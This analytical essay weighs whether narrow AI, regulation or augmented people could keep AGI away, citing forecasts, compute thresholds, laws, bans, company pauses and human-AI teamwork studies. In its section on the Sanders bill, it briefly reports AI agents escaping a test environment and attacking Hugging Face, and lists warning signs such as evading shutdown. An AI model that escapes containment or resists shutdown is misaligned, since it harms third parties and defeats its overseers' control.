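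The kind of work seems to matter more. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments. It also says that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people need a lot of effort to fix.

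These horizons are calculated from only four percentages, and the 80% figures extend the curve well below the shortest tasks in the table. OpenAI's researchers may also have given their agents harder tasks as the agents improved. But Ramez Naam reaches a similar result in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He puts the 80% horizon for real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If the real horizon doubled every four months, it would make up a 33-fold difference in about 20 months. Naam finds that it is growing much more slowly, so the gap is widening. OpenAI's figures support his finding at 80% success, but much less clearly at 50%.

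An independent test also found a gap between benchmark scores and performance on the job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general ability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Reliability matters even when a model is usually right. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, answered 62.5% of a set of financial and business analysis questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, that would mean about 91% accuracy on each attempt. More likely, the model is dependable on some questions and unreliable on others, so a user who cannot tell which are which has to check every answer.

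### Learning, data and the physical world

Some of the unreliability probably comes from models' difficulty learning on the job. METR compares the people it timed to new hires because they knew little about the particular project. Naam cites an estimate that experts in the relevant field could do the tasks up to ten times faster. That difference is a rough measure of how much experience helps, and a model that approaches each task as a new hire would lacks most of that benefit.

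Developers partly make up for this by giving models notes and records of earlier work. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that such notes can help greatly, because both runs used the same model and the adapter changed only what the model could carry forward. But a game lasts minutes or hours, and nobody has yet shown that notes can replace years of experience in a company, much of which people never write down.

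Models also need far more data than people do. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or very roughly 27 trillion words. Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on a human-scale amount of text, may use at most 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by the age of 13. Qwen3 used about 270,000 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, because Qwen3 also learned dozens of languages and several sciences. A trained model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. But the difference matters for jobs where only a few examples exist.

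AI is further behind on physical work. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, robot-control systems tried 50 household activities in a detailed simulation, and the winning system scored 26% with partial credit. Systems may have improved in the year since, but a simulated kitchen is easier than a real one. This gap matters mainly for definitions of AGI that include physical work, such as the one Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used.

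In September 2026, LeCun told the French publication Alliancy that language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He bases one of his arguments on how much data a child takes in through sight. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that a system has to learn how the world works mainly by observing it. The argument is suggestive, but much of what the eye takes in is repetitive, so bytes of video and bytes of text aren't equally informative.

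LeCun's alternative has had modest success. V-JEPA 2, a world model that his group at Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from only 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot using it could pick up unfamiliar objects and put them where researchers wanted 65% to 80% of the time. This is good evidence that learning from video can reduce the amount of robot data needed, but it is far from showing that world models can do what language models already do.

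Even if LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, his view gives the premise limited support, because AGI would be delayed only until researchers found a better method. In 2024 LeCun himself thought human-level AI would take "several years, if not a decade". Anyone who expects AGI to stay hard for several decades needs to explain why the alternatives would also take that long. It is even harder to defend the claim that AGI will always be hard to build, because the human brain already does everything on the list of missing abilities, using about as much power as a dim light bulb.

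The remaining gaps make a delay of some years quite plausible and a delay of decades possible, but they give no particular reason to expect a permanent barrier.

### What forecasters expect

A median date for AGI leaves a 50% chance that it arrives later or not at all.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Chance of later or no arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 60% after 2050, including 20% not before 2100 |
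| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | One system that passes a conversation test, two academic tests and a video-game test | 50% after August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system", July 2026 | One system that passes a harder conversation test, answers questions in many subjects, writes programs and assembles a model car | 50% after October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% after 2047 |

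The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), a 40% chance between then and 2100, and a 20% chance of no agreement by 2100. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two separate questions. Under the same condition, superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median year, 2047. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

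AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the group's survey a year before. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the gap of almost 70 years suggests that the wording had a large effect. The survey also predates nearly all the results described above.

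Forecasters who rely on time horizons expect AGI much sooner. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives a median of about three years until AGI, even though it forecasts slower progress once training by trial and error takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The group thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the developments in the scenario, but that they were more likely than not to come after 2027. In an April 2026 update, it estimated that horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. Its forecasts depend heavily on whether doublings will keep getting faster, and there is little evidence about that yet.

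The evidence since October is mixed. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the finding led many people to expect earlier dates. Naam's figures for real work are a reason to expect later ones.

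None of these forecasts gives a probability that AGI will be late or absent because narrow AI is good enough. AI Impacts effectively excluded that possibility by telling researchers to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The Forecasting Research Institute's 20% could include it, along with bans, wars, lasting technical difficulty and disagreement among panelists about what counts as AGI. If a lack of demand accounted for as much as a quarter of that 20%, it would have about a 5% chance of delaying AGI until 2100.

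## Could regulation stop research on general AI?

If AGI is difficult but possible, someone will probably build it eventually, so a prediction that it will never arrive depends heavily on regulation stopping the people who still want to build it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave regulation a 30% chance of derailing progress before 2043. The rules would also have to allow most narrow AI, because a law that stopped both would remove the systems meant to replace AGI.

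### Limits on computation

Regulators could separate general AI from narrow AI by limiting how much computation a developer may use for training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Large general models need far more computation than most narrow systems. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4.

He proposes one threshold for reporting and a higher one as a hard limit. Each threshold has one figure for training and another for how fast a finished system runs.

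| | Training | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must report to a regulator | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP per second |
| Developers may not go higher | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

About 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach the lower speed, at which 10^25 operations would take nearly four months. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. By that estimate, AlphaFold was about five million times below the hard limit, so narrow systems like it could grow much larger before the limit affected them.

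Aguirre would count all the computation that contributed to a system's output. If ten models, each trained separately with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, wrote a report together, their combined computation would exceed the limit even though no single model's did. This is a sensible precaution if AGI might first appear as a network of agents. But the count for a distilled specialist would include the computation used to train the general model it was distilled from. The limit would therefore also restrict how good the general models used to train future specialists could become.

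The biggest difficulty is that training keeps getting more efficient. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computation needed to reach a given performance at recognising images fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If training the most capable models became more efficient at the same rate, after five years developers could achieve with 10^25 FLOP what takes 10^27 now, because 2.5^5 is about 98. Regulators would have to cut the hard limit to the current reporting threshold just to keep abilities where they are. GPT-4, released in 2023, would have exceeded that lower limit.

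Hardware also gets about 30% cheaper each year for the same performance. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of a $1 billion training run to about $1.7 million in five years. Regulators would then have to watch thousands of organisations instead of a handful. Aguirre accepts that the limits will become harder to maintain and may stop being useful, but he thinks they would provide valuable time.

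The limit may already be out of date. When he proposed 10^27 in March 2025, no existing model had used that much computation. Epoch estimated about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which xAI released that July, and found that the computation used to train leading models grows four- or fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest models probably passed 10^27 during 2026.

Aguirre designed his limit on computation mainly to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He concedes that unless the limit is quite low, it probably won't prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. A limit high enough to allow today's general models may therefore be too high to stop AGI.

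### Autonomy, generality and intelligence combined

Aguirre would control AGI itself by regulating the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. The requirements would be stricter for systems that are strong in more of the three.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and the use |
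| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| Above either limit on computation | Forbidden | Forbidden |

AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, so its developers could train it freely. This comes close to supporting the argument about narrow AI. But a system that is strong in all three is also allowed if it stays below the computation limits, and a laboratory that satisfied the regulator could build AGI.

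Aguirre also wants to discourage companies from trying, by making them strictly liable for such systems. They would have to pay for any harm even if they had not been careless, and executives could face criminal penalties for gross negligence. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that a system was narrow, weak, passive or reliably controllable. He hopes companies would then wait to build full AGI until they could make it safe. Courts could apply this kind of rule sooner than a new agency could write detailed standards. Strict liability would have less effect on a company that expected AGI to make it rich enough to pay any damages, or on a government that had made itself immune from lawsuits.

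The categories are also hard to apply. A system counts as autonomous if someone can easily make it so, and a developer can turn a chatbot into an agent with very little extra software. Most leading chatbots might therefore already belong in the strictest category that applies below the computation limits. A self-driving car that drives as well as an expert is strong in both autonomy and intelligence, so it would need registration and audits even though it can only drive. Aguirre lists DeepMind's MuZero, which learned chess, Go, shogi and Atari games, as strongly general, though many people would call it narrow.

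He would also put an expert virology system in a higher category, even if it were narrow and passive. That seems right, because a system can be dangerous without being broad. But a rule based on danger would then restrict some narrow AI too.

A limit on how general models can be would also be hard to enforce before training. A developer can estimate the computation for a training run in advance, but nobody can test how general a model is until it exists.

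### What current laws cover

The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive law on AI so far, regulates both general-purpose models and particular uses of AI. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

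None of this limits how capable a model may be. The Act also exempts AI developed only for scientific research, and it generally does not cover research and testing before a product goes on the market. Aguirre criticises it for failing to treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, and for exempting military AI.

The duties for high-risk uses are much more detailed. A company that sells a program for ranking job applications will have to manage the program's risks throughout its life, check its training data for bias, keep records of what it does, and make sure a person can oversee it. Many medical systems will face similar duties in addition to the existing rules for medical devices. The National Law Review reported that amendments in force since July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products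 such as medical devices.

A small company with a narrow tool for reading X-rays could therefore face more legal work than a laboratory that trains a much broader model for its own research. This makes sense if the aim is to protect patients and job applicants, and a general model sold for the same purpose would face the same duties. But such rules don't favour narrow AI over general AI, and they can make specialised products more expensive while general research continues.

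American states have regulated both particular uses of AI and large models. Illinois prohibits AI from providing therapy, and since January 2026 it has required employers to tell workers about any use of AI in decisions such as hiring. California's law on frontier models, also in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. The largest of them must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and all must report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. A company can comply with the California and New York laws and still train a more general model.

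The federal government has done less. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord has no legal force and, according to the Associated Press, amounts to a promise by the companies to police themselves.

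China has required security assessments of many public generative AI services since 2023, largely to control the content they produce. Those rules do not apply to companies that develop the technology without offering it to the public. The South China Morning Post reported on further rules for humanlike AI companions, which took effect in July 2026. These also apply to products rather than research.

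In September, the United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Axios reported that the dialogue was due to continue by November. The channel could help prevent an accident from becoming a conflict, but neither government has agreed to limit what it builds.

No country appears to forbid research on AGI. Existing laws mostly regulate what companies sell, how people use it, and what the largest developers must disclose.

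### Bills to ban superintelligence

Two bills introduced in September 2026 would go much further. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti describes one of them, a British bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, as the first in the world to prohibit superintelligence. Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, drafted the bill.

Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill defines superintelligence by its effects. The bill would ban AI that can seriously damage national security by neutralising, displacing or getting around human authorities. It would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could help someone build such a system.

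This definition does not separate narrow AI from general AI. It could cover a narrow hacking system able to disable the police or the army's communications, and it might allow an AGI that did every office job but had no realistic way to overpower a government. Much would depend on how strictly officials restricted the precursors.

The bill is unlikely to become law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of the House of Commons and House of Lords asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, and that the government called it the wrong approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that bills from individual members rarely pass without government support.

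The American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is more relevant to AGI because it defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition covers AGI, so the bill would ban it too. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve companies that broke the law.

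The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Standard reports that the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and that developers could not train, modify or fine-tune them during the pause. AlphaFold would be far below the threshold, but the pause could still hold back a lot of narrow AI, because developers could not fine-tune the largest general models into specialised systems.

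HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds that the bill would ban systems with warning signs of superintelligence, such as evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks or helping to design weapons of mass destruction. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. An incident in July 2026 gives this objection some support: OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A supporter could reply that these are the systems that most need to be stopped, but a ban that covered products already in use would meet more resistance than one that covered only future systems.

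The bill's chances have improved slightly. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in November, according to HK01. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January. It would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Trump has resisted much weaker rules and will be president until January 2029, so a federal ban before then looks very unlikely.

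### Calls to slow down

An open letter of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. According to Miotti, the signers include Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama. Support from both parties matters because a ban that only one party wants may not survive the next election.

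The leaders of AI companies have mostly asked for weaker measures. In September 2026, two months after the appeal *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed that the pace needed to be controlled.

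Amodei explained the limits of his position in a second essay on 30 November. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants regulators to be able to block training when the risks are unacceptable. That power could delay AGI for a long time if safety research went badly, though its purpose is to let companies build more powerful AI once they can do so safely.

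OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company wants the industry to limit how far AI may surpass people and to raise the limits as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

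perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first piece of text that actually came next, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on for n pieces. If the model gave each piece a probability of one eighth, its perplexity is 8. A better model has a lower perplexity. Unlike a limit on computation, a perplexity threshold would account for more efficient training. It also wouldn't restrict weather models or AlphaFold, because they don't predict ordinary text.

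But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that laboratories cannot easily compare their figures and that perplexity misses what a model gains by reasoning step by step before it answers. Much of the recent progress has come from that kind of reasoning. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

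### What the companies paused

The companies have stopped some of their own work. The dates below come mainly from the companies' announcements and reports by Axios and the Associated Press.

| Company | What it stopped in 2026 | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trial-and-error training of models it was preparing for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of trial-and-error training | Until 28 August |
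| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | From late September, apparently ending at least in part by November |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which suggests that the September pause had at least partly ended by then.

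These pauses show that a company can stop valuable work quickly. Anthropic's latest delay did not follow an accident, and WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement. But the pauses lasted weeks and applied to particular models or kinds of training. Anthropic has moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work during its delay, and some of that work may make later models easier to train and sell.

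Competition also limits how long a company will wait. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only with a significant lead over its competitors. A News reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. A shared rule would remove much of this disadvantage, but only if it applied to every serious competitor.

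### Technologies that countries held back

Human reproductive cloning is probably the most encouraging precedent. Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult animal's cell. Dozens of countries have since banned cloning people. The United States has no federal ban, and a United Nations declaration against human cloning is not binding. Yet nobody has shown credible evidence of a cloned baby, even though Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys.

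The ban on cloning people has been easy to keep because cloning is dangerous for the child and offers very little to most people who want children, since they can use fertility treatment or adopt. Forbidding it also doesn't make a country poorer or weaker than its neighbours. The line between what is banned and what is allowed is also clear. A British law of 2001 made it a crime to place an embryo in a woman unless it had been created by fertilisation, but scientists could still clone embryos for research with a licence.

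This resembles what supporters of narrow AI would like, since the law stopped one use and left useful related research legal. But a cloned embryo cannot become a child unless someone implants it. A law that allowed AGI research and banned only the release of AGI would let a laboratory build a working AGI, which could do research or write software there without being released.

A scientist with modest resources can break such a norm. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos, which scientists widely considered unacceptable. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but the children had already been born. The work needed only a small team and ordinary laboratory equipment. AGI currently seems to need very large data centres, so a lone violation is much less likely.

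Nuclear power shows that a rich country can give up a useful technology for decades. Austria built a reactor at Zwentendorf, but voters narrowly decided in 1978 not to switch it on, and it has never run. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. Both countries had other ways to produce electricity. People who argue that narrow AI could make AGI unnecessary similarly assume that other systems can do AGI's work.

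But other countries kept building reactors. France gets most of its electricity from them, China has built dozens, and the World Nuclear Association reported that the world's reactors generated more electricity in 2024 than in any earlier year. Decisions like Austria's can also be reversed. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and its government is now working to allow nuclear power again. Austria could do without nuclear power whatever France did, but a country that gave up AGI would still be affected by an AGI built elsewhere.

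The ban on biological weapons is a warning about international agreements. The 1972 treaty had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty strengthened the belief that such weapons are unacceptable, but it could not stop a powerful government that wanted them and expected to hide them.

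AGI currently has few of the features that made the ban on cloning easy to keep. Companies and governments want it badly, a country that has it might gain a large economic or military advantage, and there is no agreed threshold for what counts as AGI. Excellent narrow AI could make a ban on AGI easier to keep by reducing demand for it, although the military motive might remain.

### One country or the whole world

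A ban in one country may delay AGI very little. Suppose that the leading country stops for B years and the next country is L years behind. If the second country continues at the same speed, the first AGI in the world arrives later by

delay = the smaller of B and L

Amodei estimates that American models are usually 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, a ten-year ban in the United States alone would delay AGI by no more than about a year. The delay could be longer if Chinese laboratories rely on copying American advances, or shorter if American researchers move abroad. Aguirre also argues that developers can usually avoid a local ban by moving.

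A worldwide ban on AI would be easier to enforce than a ban on many other technologies because so few companies make the equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Aguirre therefore wants the United States and China to agree on limits that an international agency would check, as inspectors do for nuclear material.

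Some of the checking could happen inside the chips. A chip could stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed its licence, or be limited to connecting with an approved number of others. Its reply to a signed message could also show roughly where it is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. Many phones already contain similar security hardware. These checks would work less well against chips already sold without the features, or against a government that learned to make its own chips. And as training becomes more efficient, it would eventually need so few chips that they could be easily hidden.

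The political conditions are further from being met than the technical ones. Aguirre writes that at least the United States and China would each have to decide not to build superintelligence, and he admits that the record of preventing major powers from developing technologies they strongly want "isn't great". CBS News reported in September that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who responded to Amodei's first essay by warning against "fearmongering" and "vicious competition". Both governments say they want AI to be safe, but neither has offered to give up AGI if the other does. A serious accident could change this quickly. Without one, regulation seems more likely to slow some developers for months or a few years than to stop all of them permanently.

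## Could augmented people take the place of AGI?

A ban on AGI would be easier to maintain if few people had any use for AGI, but specialised systems alone may leave too much valuable work undone. The sixth premise is that augmented people can do the rest. Enough of them would have to become good at new and loosely defined work soon enough to matter, though they would not have to match AGI at everything.

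### An old plan for partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider conceded that machines might eventually dominate thinking, but he expected "a fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. He cited an Air Force estimate that machines would not solve important military problems by themselves until 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen might be ten or 500.

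Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his thinking time went on preparation, such as looking up data and plotting graphs. If a computer had done all of that, he could have done more than six times as much work.

Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, set out a more ambitious plan in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He treated a person's language, tools, methods and training as one system, and thought that improving any part could improve the whole. To show how much tools matter, he tied a brick to a pencil and asked people to write with it. He wanted to start by augmenting the researchers who were developing these tools, so that each improvement would help them make the next.

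Licklider saw partnership between people and computers as a stage before machines that think alone. The sixth premise holds only if that partnership lasts much longer than he expected, or at least works well enough that people see no need for AGI.

### How well people and AI work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper reports its results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

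People did much better with AI than without it. The difference was 0.64 standard deviations, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 74% of unassisted people. But teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

| Experiments | Team compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
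| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the people | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 measurements and could be due to chance. The evidence for the last two results is much stronger. One set of experiments illustrates them clearly because it used the same procedure and equally accurate AI for different tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

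In more than 95% of the teams, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This judgement gets harder as AI improves. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the AI is right with probability a. A person overrules a share d of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. The team's accuracy is then

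a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

The person improves on the AI only if d/f is greater than a/(1 − a). If the AI is right 75% of the time, the person has to be more than three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 99% of the time, the person has to be more than 99 times as likely.

People advised by an AI often do much worse than they would by always following its advice. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports an experiment on detecting lies in which people advised by a model with 90% accuracy were right only 76% of the time. They would have been right 89% of the time had they always followed the advice. Going against it in one case out of six, chosen at random, would have lowered their accuracy by about as much.

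Newer AI has not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but human-AI teams again did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from the small minority of experiments that also tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the agents' mistakes may remain. They also included only peer-reviewed work, and many of the experiments probably used models that are now out of date.

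People and AI may be able to work together better. In the newer analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers caution that this is only a correlation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Tentative evidence suggests that teams did somewhat better when people found out whether their decisions had been right.

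The averages also weaken the sixth premise less than they seem to. The premise is about work that specialised systems do badly, so people will usually be better at it than the AI, and teams outperformed both partners when the person was better. The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that neither partner could do alone. For now, software augmentation is a reasonable way to fill gaps left by narrow AI. But its advantage depends on people staying better than AI at that work, and an AGI would by definition be about as good as people at nearly all of it.

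### The partnership in chess

In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played the first match of advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. He hoped that people would contribute strategy while the programs calculated moves and prevented blunders. "Freestyle" tournaments later allowed teams to use any combination of people and programs, and in 2005 two amateurs who were skilled at using chess software won one against teams that included grandmasters. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that human–machine teams in the tournaments of 2005 to 2008 outperformed both the best people and the best programs.

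The teams' lead over the programs was probably small. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports that a program playing without human help came third. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances by teams and about as many by programs alone from the same years. When he ranked the performances by how often they matched the move Stockfish rated best, teams took 85 of the top 100 places. But when he ranked them by the average size of their errors, teams took slightly fewer of the top places than programs did.

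Gwern described how people had less to add as chess programs improved. The best human partners became those who were good at choosing and adjusting programs, not necessarily at chess. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers* reported that by 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen thought teams of people and programs were increasingly losing their advantage over programs alone. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, a program came first and the best team with a human member came third.

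People are no longer needed even to choose between chess programs. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a Google DeepMind system that combines up to ten versions of AlphaZero and switches to another when one gets stuck. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, calls a person in this role an "asymmetric error channel", because they have few chances to improve the program's move and many to make it worse.

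*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) relays Gwern's conclusion that no useful combination of person and machine will last more than ten years. One reader objected that chess has a limited set of moves and hides nothing from the players, so nobody should generalise from it to all human work. Gwern replied that Kasparov and Cowen should not have used chess to argue for partnership either.

The objection is fair, because chess players all have the same goal, while a company or a research group has to decide what its goal should be. A person could keep doing that long after AI had taken over the individual decisions. Shoresh also simulated teams that paired a program imitating human players with a much stronger one, and found that the two could in principle play better together than either did alone. But chess shows that a partnership can work well and still be temporary. The partnership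 in chess remained useful for roughly ten to fifteen years after Deep Blue's victory, about as long as Licklider had guessed.

### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that chess is unusual. They think the ability to use other intelligent systems as tools makes people special, and they expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world mental tasks. In many areas, chance limits how well anyone can do, and they believe people are already close to that limit. They expect people to spend more of their working time specifying what AI should do and overseeing it.

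They offer two predictions to test this view. The first is that AI will "not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is that the same will be true of persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that both predictions need to be more precise, since it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

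In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion in nearly 19,000 conversations. Volunteers rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or AI arguing for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

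The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The coaching was a kind of software augmentation. Over about eight hours, the debaters could practise against the AI, review their old conversations, and see what the AI would have written in their place. Their score rose by one point, which could be due to chance. The study did not test debaters who could use AI during the conversation, which is how an augmented persuader would probably work.

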